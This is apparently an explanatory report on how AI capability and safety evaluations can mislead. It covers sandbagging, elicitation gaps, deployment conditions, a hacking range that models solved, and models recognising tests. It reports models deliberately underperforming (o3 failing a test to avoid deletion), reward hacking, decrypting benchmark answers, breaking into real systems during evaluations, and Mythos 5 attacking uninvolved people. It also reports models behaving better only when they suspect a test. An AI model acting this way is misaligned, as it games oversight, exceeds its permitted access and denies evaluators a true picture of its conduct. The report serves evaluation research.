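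Evaluators who lack good examples can have the model attempt problems and reward it for correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming, but it worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one. The model hardly ever produced a correct solution by chance, so there was almost nothing to reward.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder version of the problem. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and another team had to identify those two. Prompting misled the second team because one of the two improved less in response to new prompts than some of the honest models did. Fine-tuning on a single correct example of the tested task restored that model's full performance.

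The other model hid its ability on only one test, a set of hacking exercises, so training it on different tasks revealed nothing. The team ran out of time before it could train the model on the hacking exercises. It later found that training on one example would have raised the model's score by about 35 points, although the password raised it by only 13. Training can therefore add performance as well as uncover it. Training also improved some of the honest models, one of them by 10 points. These gains were unhelpful to a team looking for hidden abilities, but an evaluator looking for an upper bound would want to know about them, at least if users could fine-tune the model.

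A later experiment shows that fine-tuning can also do worse than a simple prompt. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares ways of recovering hidden skills from four small models from Mistral. The researchers hid the skill in two of them with a password, and in the other two with circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal activity behind a response. Each pair had one "base" model, trained only to continue text, and one also trained to follow instructions.

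| Accuracy after | Password, base | Password, instructed | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Starting the model's answer for it | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |

None of the four methods was best on every model. Worked examples did better than fine-tuning on both password-locked models but worse on both circuit-broken ones. Fine-tuning was also erratic, with a standard deviation of 17 points across five repeats in one case. An evaluator who did not know how a skill was hidden would have to try several methods, several times each, and take the best result.

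Together, the experiments support fine-tuning as a check when evaluators have correct examples of the exact task they are worried about. Evaluators are least likely to have such examples for skills beyond those of the people or models providing the examples, and a claim to have ruled out a hazard may depend on those skills. Training on rewards can replace examples only if the model sometimes succeeds by chance.

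The planted skills may also have been unusually easy to recover, because Greenblatt and colleagues had first trained their models to be good at the hidden task. In a small-scale comparison, models that had hidden the skill from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples to recover it as models that learned to hide it later.

### Whether evaluators can outdo users

A model's failure on a dangerous task can still be informative if the evaluators tried harder than users will. Evaluators can test a version that does not refuse, fine-tune it, read the records of failed runs to correct simple faults, and pay for long runs. If a skilled team does all this and still can't get the model to complete the task, most people using the public version will probably fail too.

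How reassuring this is depends on the hazard. If serious harm requires thousands of ordinary people to succeed, as with small-scale fraud, the typical user matters most and the evaluators' advantage is good evidence. But if one success is enough, the most capable and persistent user matters. An evaluation team better than 99.9% of a million users is still no better than the other 1,000.

The evaluators' advantage also depends on the elicitation method. Fine-tuning requires access and some expertise, while running a model for longer mainly requires money. AISI's study of network attacks found that operators needed no particular technical skill to get the gains from a tenfold larger budget. Evaluators have a fixed period before release, but users can keep trying for as long as the model is available, with better agent software and cheaper tokens each year. Davidson and colleagues therefore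 suggested that developers leave a safety buffer by introducing protective measures before a model's tested ability reaches the level they consider dangerous.

Two evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra illustrate how the limits a team finds in a model can depend on the team's tests. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the same model had compromised AISI's hardest simulated network, which had strong security controls and no deliberately planted weakness, in every completed run. The targets differed, and a set-up error gave the models in AISI's test some extra access at the start, so the two results do not measure an elicitation gap. They still show why it was safer for Irregular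 to report what it observed than to claim that the model could not attack such targets.

An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt at AISI's network. The two newer models succeeded, so the task was possible in that set-up and a broken test can't explain the failure. GPT-5.6 Sol might still have needed different prompts, better tools or more attempts.

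## Deployment conditions that capability evaluations leave out

Even if evaluators get a model's best possible performance, their result applies only to the users, tools, safeguards and targets in the test. The model's operating conditions are those of its deployment, including anything people do to it after release, and they can make it more or less dangerous than its evaluation suggested.

### Eight conditions that can change the result

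| Condition | How use can be more dangerous than the test | How use can be less dangerous than the test |
|---|---|---|
| Users' skill and number | Some users are more skilled than the testers, and there are far more of them | Beginners cannot spot the model's mistakes or carry out its advice |
| Tools and internet access | Users connect the model to tools that the testers never tried | Testers allow access that the public product lacks |
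| Length of work | Users let the model run for longer | Users give up sooner than the testers did |
| Other models and agents | One model supplies what another gets wrong or refuses | Defenders use models too |
| Safeguards | Users find ways round them, or thieves take the model and remove them | Filters block requests that the test version accepted |
| Active defenders | The target is less secure than the test network | Security staff notice the attack and stop it |
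| Changes after release | Further training or new software adds abilities | Software makers fix the weaknesses that the model could exploit |
| Use inside the company before release | Staff run versions with fewer restrictions before evaluators have finished | The company knows who the users are and can monitor them |

A developer who wants to rule out a hazard has to account for the differences between testing and deployment that make use more dangerous, while someone who wants to show that the hazard is real has to account for those that make it less dangerous.

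Evaluators create some differences between test and deployment conditions deliberately. AISI turns on internet access in its hacking tests because a capable human attacker would have it. According to CyberScoop, the institute acknowledged that testing models with internet access and without the developers' filters does not reflect how companies offer them to the public.

Eight conditions give 256 combinations even if each has only two settings. Evaluators can automate the tests for some of these, but a trial with human users can take months. They therefore have to judge beforehand which differences are likely to matter.

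### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

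The tasks modelled the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using one that does not cause disease. Participants practised measuring small volumes of liquid, then grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced the virus and measured RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus.

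| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (*P* = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (*P* = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all the data | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

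*P* is the chance of seeing an advantage at least this large if the models made no difference.

The models made no significant difference to the main outcome, but the interval is wide enough that they could have cut success from the internet group's 6.6% to under 2% or raised it to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It would probably have missed a doubling, so premise 2 of a rule-out claim is weak here.

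Several secondary results favoured the models. Participants who had them grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The pooled estimate gives an 86% probability that models help with a typical task of this kind, probably by less than a factor of 2.62. These results deserve some caution because Hong and colleagues devised the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, and did not adjust for having made several comparisons. The difference in growing cells was also significant only among regular attenders.

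The chat records suggest that the models may not have helped more because they often gave participants the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, although their step-by-step instructions for growing cells were usable. Participants with models submitted their first orders for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text does.

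### Who and what the trial did not cover

The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They worked alone, could not ask other people for help, and could not study the tasks outside the sessions. A trained biologist might get more from the same models by recognising bad advice and asking better questions. A group could also divide the work among people with different skills.

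The trial used models available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in mid-2025. Two newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in its last weeks. The companies' safety classifiers, separate systems that block dangerous exchanges, were off, so they cannot have caused the participants' failures. But the result is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, or about software that combines a model with specialised biological tools.

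Hong and colleagues also gave participants an equipped laboratory and suitable materials, simplified the DNA work, and had them do the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through from start to finish. Someone working outside the trial would have to manage without these advantages, so in these respects the test was easier than real use. The researchers caution against using their results to estimate the worst case.

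The trial also fixed the number of participants. If models encouraged twice as many people to attempt a project without improving anyone's chance of success, the number of successes would still double. A larger share of participants with models than without them started the tasks, but this is only indirect evidence about whether models would encourage people to take up such work.

An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared beginners using OpenAI's o1 model and the internet with beginners using only the internet. It was too small to give statistically significant results either.

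### Why written tests looked more alarming

The leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of written questions about practical laboratory problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and reports a study of whether models help beginners with such questions. In the study, 57 beginners used a computer to work on biology problems, some with models and some with only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

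Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that had expert scores, they also did better than experts who had no AI. Models helped much more with written problems than in the laboratory. The age of the models does not explain this difference, because the two studies offered many of the same ones, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

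The ratios are not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy while Hong and colleagues measured whether people completed physical tasks. The participants also differed, and some in the Zhang study had experience testing AI models. The most plausible explanation is still that written problems leave out the manual part of the work. They also supply a clear question, whereas a beginner in a laboratory may not know what has gone wrong or what to ask.

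In the computer study, models working alone often scored higher than beginners using them, so some beginners must have failed to use, or overruled, good answers the models could have given. A trial with typical users can measure typical use realistically and still underestimate what a skilled user could do. A written test of the model alone may overestimate what a beginner could do in a laboratory. Evaluators need to decide whose success matters for the hazard before choosing between these two kinds of test.

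### A simulated company with no security staff

AISI's hardest network test, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. The typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

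The formula for failure-free trials can also give a lower bound on a model's success rate. If a model succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs, the 95% lower bound is 0.05^(1/12), or 78%. The result is therefore strong evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do in that network, but the bound does not apply to its success rate in a different network.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, summarises the caveats in AISI's technical report. Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-defended company:

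- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- Automatic protection was running on the computers, but no people or AI systems responded to signs of an attack.
- One set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A set-up error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

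Zero Energy left out people who might have interrupted the attack, much as Thiokol's bench tests of O-rings left out gas pressure. Both lacked something that helps to prevent harm in real use. A median run of 15.4 hours would give an alert security team most of a day to notice something wrong.

Other conditions could have made the test harder than real use. Zorz reports that AISI thinks better agent software, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results. AISI gave the models an objective and no other help, and it did not measure how much they could assist a human attacker. The simulated company also followed many good security practices that real companies neglect, and it had none of the old, forgotten systems that build up in real networks. But the simulation did not include cloud services, which most organisations now rely on, so it is unclear how far the result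 applies to those organisations.

OpenAI rates both models as Critical for hacking, its highest risk level. It says a model reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. AISI considered its results consistent with that rating. Neither model needed a planted weakness or human guidance, and both did original security research to get in, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. Because the tests had no defenders, they don't show that either model would succeed against any given company, but they are still evidence of the ability itself.

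AISI could measure how much active defenders matter by running the test on the same network with and without a security team. It could also repeat the test with the set-up error corrected. If the success rate fell sharply when a team was present, the current result would overstate the danger to companies with such teams, but would still be relevant to the many organisations without one.

### How long a negative result lasts

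In July 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that the model had "clear limitations against hardened targets". GPT-5.6 Sol later failed every attempt at Zero Energy. These findings may still be true of GPT-5.6 Sol, but a broader conclusion that AI models could not break into a hardened network would have been wrong within months.

In September, Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on a test that requires models to find unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges, but that may also change soon.

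AISI's networks became outdated almost as quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's earlier, weakly defended network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, models were completing a much harder network, Zero Energy, every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

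The rate of progress gives a rough idea of how long a safety margin lasts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking task leading models can handle doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised that estimate to 4.7 months.

Suppose the best model can handle tasks only a quarter as long as those evaluators consider dangerous. That length has to double twice to reach the danger level, which takes 16 months at the November rate but only 9.4 months at the February rate. This assumes steady progress, and newer models have already done better than AISI's earlier projections. A developer relying on such a margin should therefore expect to repeat the test well before the margin runs out.

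### Testing with safeguards and without them

Because AISI tested the models without their safeguards, its results do not show how easily a member of the public could use them for an attack. A simple formula separates what a model can do from what its safeguards let through:

chance that an attempted misuse succeeds = chance of getting past the safeguards × chance that the model can then do the task

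Two hypothetical models each give an attempt at a dangerous task a 1% chance of success. The first would always succeed without its safeguards, which stop 99% of attempts. The second has no safeguards but succeeds only 1% of the time. If someone steals the first model and removes its safeguards, the chance rises to 100%, while stealing the second leaves it at 1%.

Testing a model without safeguards measures what it can do, and therefore how dangerous it would be if the safeguards failed, while testing it with them measures how well they work against people who try to get round them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should report both. A model may appear safe only because it lacks dangerous abilities, in which case it is unclear whether its safeguards would be adequate for a more capable successor. Reliable refusals in tests also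 don't show how much harm would follow if the refusals failed.

In an illustrative comparison of four 2024 models, FAR.AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 scored similarly, at 70 to 75%, on questions about potentially dangerous chemistry. When FAR.AI rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A test of knowledge alone would have missed this difference. The knowledge scores were only a stand-in for a full test of ability, because FAR.AI had no access to versions of the models without safeguards.

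Developers' reports at the time differed in how they covered safeguards. OpenAI published results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic reported on versions of its models that rarely refused, but not on how well the public versions' safeguards worked. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with its safeguards.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the refusal rate is not enough to determine the chance of a successful attack. Suppose each request has an independent 8.5% chance of being accepted. A user who needs only one accepted request and can try ten has a 59% chance of success. If the attack needs two separate requests to be accepted, with one try at each, the chance is only 0.7%. The refusal rate also does not measure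 the effect of OpenAI's account monitoring or the stricter limits it applies to accounts it considers high-risk.

### Models that anyone can download

A model's weights are the numbers its developer sets through training. Some developers publish them, so anyone with suitable computers can run and change the model. The developer then cannot see how people use their copies, and cannot impose new safeguards on those copies or withdraw them.

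A test with safeguards on therefore does little to rule out misuse of an open-weight model, because a user can train the model not to refuse. To rule out the hazard, the developer has to test what the model can do without safeguards and after any further training that users could afford. Even that test covers only the training methods and tools that exist at the time. A developer that offers a model only through its own service can at least test each new version and tool before adding it.

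In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers were combining agent software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. Security testers originally developed the software to help find weaknesses in their own systems. A developer that tested its model alone, or with ordinary agent software, would not have covered its use with this software.

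Open models also affect how long a result about the leading closed models stays relevant. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in hacking ability, and by July 2026 it had measured a smaller gap. With a lag of 6 to 10 months, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 abilities between March and July 2027. The safeguards on GPT-6 Astra would then do little to keep those abilities from attackers. AISI cautions that open models may take longer to match the latest large jumps in ability.

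### Use inside the company before release

A developer's own staff use a model before the public does, often with fewer refusals and more access. An evaluation completed just before public release comes too late to rule out harm from this use.

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own models, which it was evaluating at the time. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and all had reduced refusals for hacking. No public user was involved, so safeguards designed for the public product could not have prevented the intrusion.

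Other developers had similar problems. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic methods. AISI had its own incident in an exercise with seven models and 122 runs. According to CyberScoop, the institute accepted that its choice of test conditions had partly enabled the models' behaviour, but said it had not expected anything so severe.

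These incidents show that evaluating a model can be hazardous. Evaluators turn off safeguards and provide internet access to avoid underestimating the model's abilities, but this also increases the harm it could do if it leaves the test environment. A developer therefore needs some evidence about a model's abilities, and strong containment, before it runs the most demanding tests. It also needs a separate assessment for internal use that covers the access staff and automated agents actually have.

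### Comparing forecasts with what happened

The most direct way to check an evaluation is to predict what a model will do in use and then look. OpenAI researchers did this for unwanted behaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Take a sample of real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed.
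2. Cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Count how often the replies show each kind of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool.
4. After release, count the same behaviours in real conversations and compare.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half between models, the method correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. On the types of behaviour where they could compare the two methods, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual tests with deliberately difficult prompts. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

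The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in how tools behaved, and less to changes in what users asked about. With a perfectly simulated environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even a large sample of real conversations did not cover one of the conditions that affected the result.

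In this case, the evaluation missed how often misbehaviour occurred rather than a dangerous ability. Dangerous abilities are harder to check in the same way, because successful misuse is rare and the people responsible try to hide it.

The laboratory trial does not show that concern about the models' effect was a false alarm, although forecasters overestimated how many participants would succeed. Before the results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The forecasters expected models to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

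Warnings about hacking are also hard to judge. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI could transform cyber attacks and defence within months. By late September, software makers were releasing security fixes at record rates, but experts had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. They had still not seen one at the start of November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks assisted by AI.

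The November reports are compatible because they concern different kinds of attack. Experts were looking for attacks that exploited the many newly discovered weaknesses, whereas the NCSC said that the AI-assisted attacks it had seen used familiar ones. It also said that the attackers' tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. The rise therefore does not confirm what evaluators found in the strongest models. The earlier quiet period does not show that those findings were a false alarm either, since safeguards, faster fixes or delay could each explain it.

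## When the model can tell a test from real use

Unlike a metal part, an AI model processes any signs of a test along with the rest of its input, and those signs can change what it does.

Car software detected tests before AI models did. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of selling about 482,000 diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. According to the EPA's notice of violation, the software tracked steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the test procedure, the emissions controls worked fully. On the road the software switched to other settings, and the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

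The laboratory readings were accurate because the engines ran cleanly during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on public roads.

Volkswagen's software contained a deliberate rule for detecting tests. During training, an AI model could learn to respond to signs of a test without anyone intending it, and its developers could not find the rule by reading the model's weights.

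### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates this recognition from two possible effects, which are that the model mentions the test in its output and that it behaves differently as a result. Any of these three can be present without the others being visible.

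Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators search this text for remarks about testing. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that made such remarks.

How often a model says it is being tested is a poor measure of how often it recognizes a test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who counted only the disclosures would have concluded that awareness was falling.

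### Why tests of behaviour are more exposed

A propensity evaluation measures how a model chooses to behave, for example whether it deceives users or resists being shut down. A model that recognises a test can undermine this kind of evaluation more directly than a dangerous-capability evaluation, because it can choose to behave well during the test but can't demonstrate an ability it lacks.

Capability evaluations have the same problem, because a model that recognises a test of a dangerous skill could deliberately underperform, which is often called sandbagging. Failing the test would then not be evidence that the model lacked the skill. Fine-tuning recovers some hidden skills, as the password experiments showed, but only under certain conditions.

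There is limited evidence that models deliberately underperform on tests without being prompted to. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a December 2025 AISI report, says that models could sometimes underperform when prompted, but that there was not yet evidence of spontaneous attempts. O'Brien describes a case in between, a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o3 model deliberately failed a chemistry test after finding a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. Nobody had instructed o3 to preserve itself, but the note supplied a motive that most tests do not.

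Recognising a test can also raise a model's capability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs of BrowseComp, a benchmark that measures how well models find obscure information on the web. In some runs, the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. The model's score then overstated its skill at searching, although decrypting the answers also took ability.

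### What the awareness figures count

In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Considering the possibility is a low threshold, because a model could do so every time and still act as though the people involved were real.

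Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2, published in November, is 43%, but it uses a stricter definition. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, sets out the method:

1. An automated audit puts the model through many scenarios and records a transcript of each.
2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript.
3. A judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect a belief that the situation is a test to a concrete choice.

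The 43% is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more. The equivalent figures were 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic did not report how the awareness changed the model's choices or by how much. It might have prevented serious misbehaviour in some transcripts and changed something trivial in others. AISI and Anthropic also used different tests, so subtracting 43% from 96% does not give the share of cases in which awareness made no difference.

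Neither figure shows how often the model suspects a test during real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured whether models can tell tests from real use. They gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

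They report the results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's family of closed models the newest did best. Needham and colleagues' earlier study of 1,000 transcripts found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents carrying out tasks.

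These scores measure how well a model recognises a test when asked to look for one, not how often it does so unprompted. They also depend on which model wrote the conversation. Li and colleagues found that conversations written by Claude models generally looked more like real use, whichever model was judging. The identity of the model that wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in scores for real transcripts. A model may therefore appear to recognise tests partly because it is reacting to another model's style.

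Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of asking it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) did this with six open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They compared the activity produced by 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair described a real user and the other an evaluator. They averaged the differences to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activity lay along it. In every model, scores from at least one layer separated benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7.

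When the same models answered prompts from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness of being tested. The internal score correlated only weakly with whether an answer mentioned testing, below 0.19 in every model. Benchmark questions differ from ordinary conversations in topic, style and length, so the internal score may partly reflect those differences. Heidari and colleagues doubt this is the main explanation, because their pairs kept style and content the same.

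### When recognition makes a result misleading

A high rate of recognition does not by itself make a test misleading. Let *h* be the share of test cases that a model treats as tests, and *f* the share of real cases that it mistakes for tests. Let *m*ₜ be its rate of misbehaviour when it believes it is in a test, and *m*ᵣ the rate when it believes the situation is real. If the test otherwise matches real use:

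actual rate − measured rate = (*h* − *f*) × (*m*ᵣ − *m*ₜ)

The error is zero if the model behaves the same way whatever it believes. It is also zero if the model suspects a test equally often in tests and in real use. Some hypothetical cases show how much this matters:

| Tests treated as tests (*h*) | Real cases treated as tests (*f*) | Misbehaviour if it believes test / real | Measured rate | Actual rate |
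|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% / 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 10% | 0% / 10% | 2% | 9% |
| 96% | 96% | 0% / 10% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 96% | 5% | 0% / 10% | 0.4% | 9.5% |

Test results for a model that treats 96% of tests as tests could therefore be accurate, or could understate misbehaviour by a factor of about 24. The evaluator also needs to know *f* and the two rates of misbehaviour. A developer can estimate *f* from real conversations, but measuring how the model's belief affects its behaviour requires changing that belief.

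### Changing what the model believes

A model can most easily tell a test from real use when it is told that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a task that tempts a model to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with it | Change |
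|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | 4 points lower |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | 27 points lower |

Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The experiment therefore bears on the awareness figures for Mythos, but it used a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The sentence telling the model that a benchmark measures its behaviour may also have acted as an instruction by hinting at how to behave. The 34% figure may not be the rate in real use, because the model may have suspected a test in some runs without the sentence.

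Telling a model about a test can make it less cautious. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests when told that safety researchers would review its response. The same message made Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 22 points more likely to refuse. A test that includes such a message could therefore make Opus look more dangerous than it is and Qwen look safer. Opus may have refused less often because the mention of safety researchers made harmful requests look like legitimate research.

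Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning on the prompts used for that comparison. Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied this difference between what a model says and what it does more directly in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained models to use type hints, short labels that programmers add to code, more often in tests than in real use, which gave them a harmless difference in behaviour that they could count. They then regenerated parts of the model's reasoning until they could detect no mention of testing. The model still used type hints more often in tests, by 7.0%, and in a smaller replication with another model the difference was 65.3%.

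This shows that a model can tell a test from real use and act on the difference without mentioning it, but not how often ordinary models do so, because the researchers had trained the model to behave this way.

Another method, called steering, changes the model's internal activity while it writes. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* describes steering several open reasoning models towards or away from test awareness. The effect on safety behaviour was significant but differed between models. Heidari and colleagues found that steering could also make models talk about testing. In the three models with clear results, the largest increases in the average awareness score ranged from about 0.2 to 1.5, on a scale from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to the test). In the fourth, the effect was irregular and many settings produced empty answers, so behaviour may change under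 strong steering only because the steering has damaged the model.

### Remarks that do not change conduct

A sceptic can accept the awareness figures and still doubt that they matter. Models are trained on text that discusses AI tests, so they may mention testing without it changing their behaviour.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a web page on Claude Mythos Preview, summarises Anthropic's finding that the model made about 30% more remarks about testing than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them, with little change in how it reasoned about tests. Researchers have found that models refuse more often in answers that mention a test, but a blatantly harmful or artificial request could cause both the refusal and the remark.

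In AISI's security incident in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a hacking evaluation by tampering with software they relied on, though they had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

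If the model had attacked only because it believed no real people were involved, it should have stopped in those situations. Its remarks about simulation therefore do not fully explain its behaviour and may have been excuses. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model states in its reasoning that the situation is simulated. An evaluator who dismissed every such case would be assuming that the model can reliably tell when people are real.

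XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this investigation. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised the test.

To tell whether test recognition or training explains the improvement, researchers would need to give old and new models the same tasks and change only whether the models classify the setting as a test or real use. If a new model's advantage disappears when it classifies the setting as real use, recognition explains the improvement. If the advantage remains, training is the better explanation.

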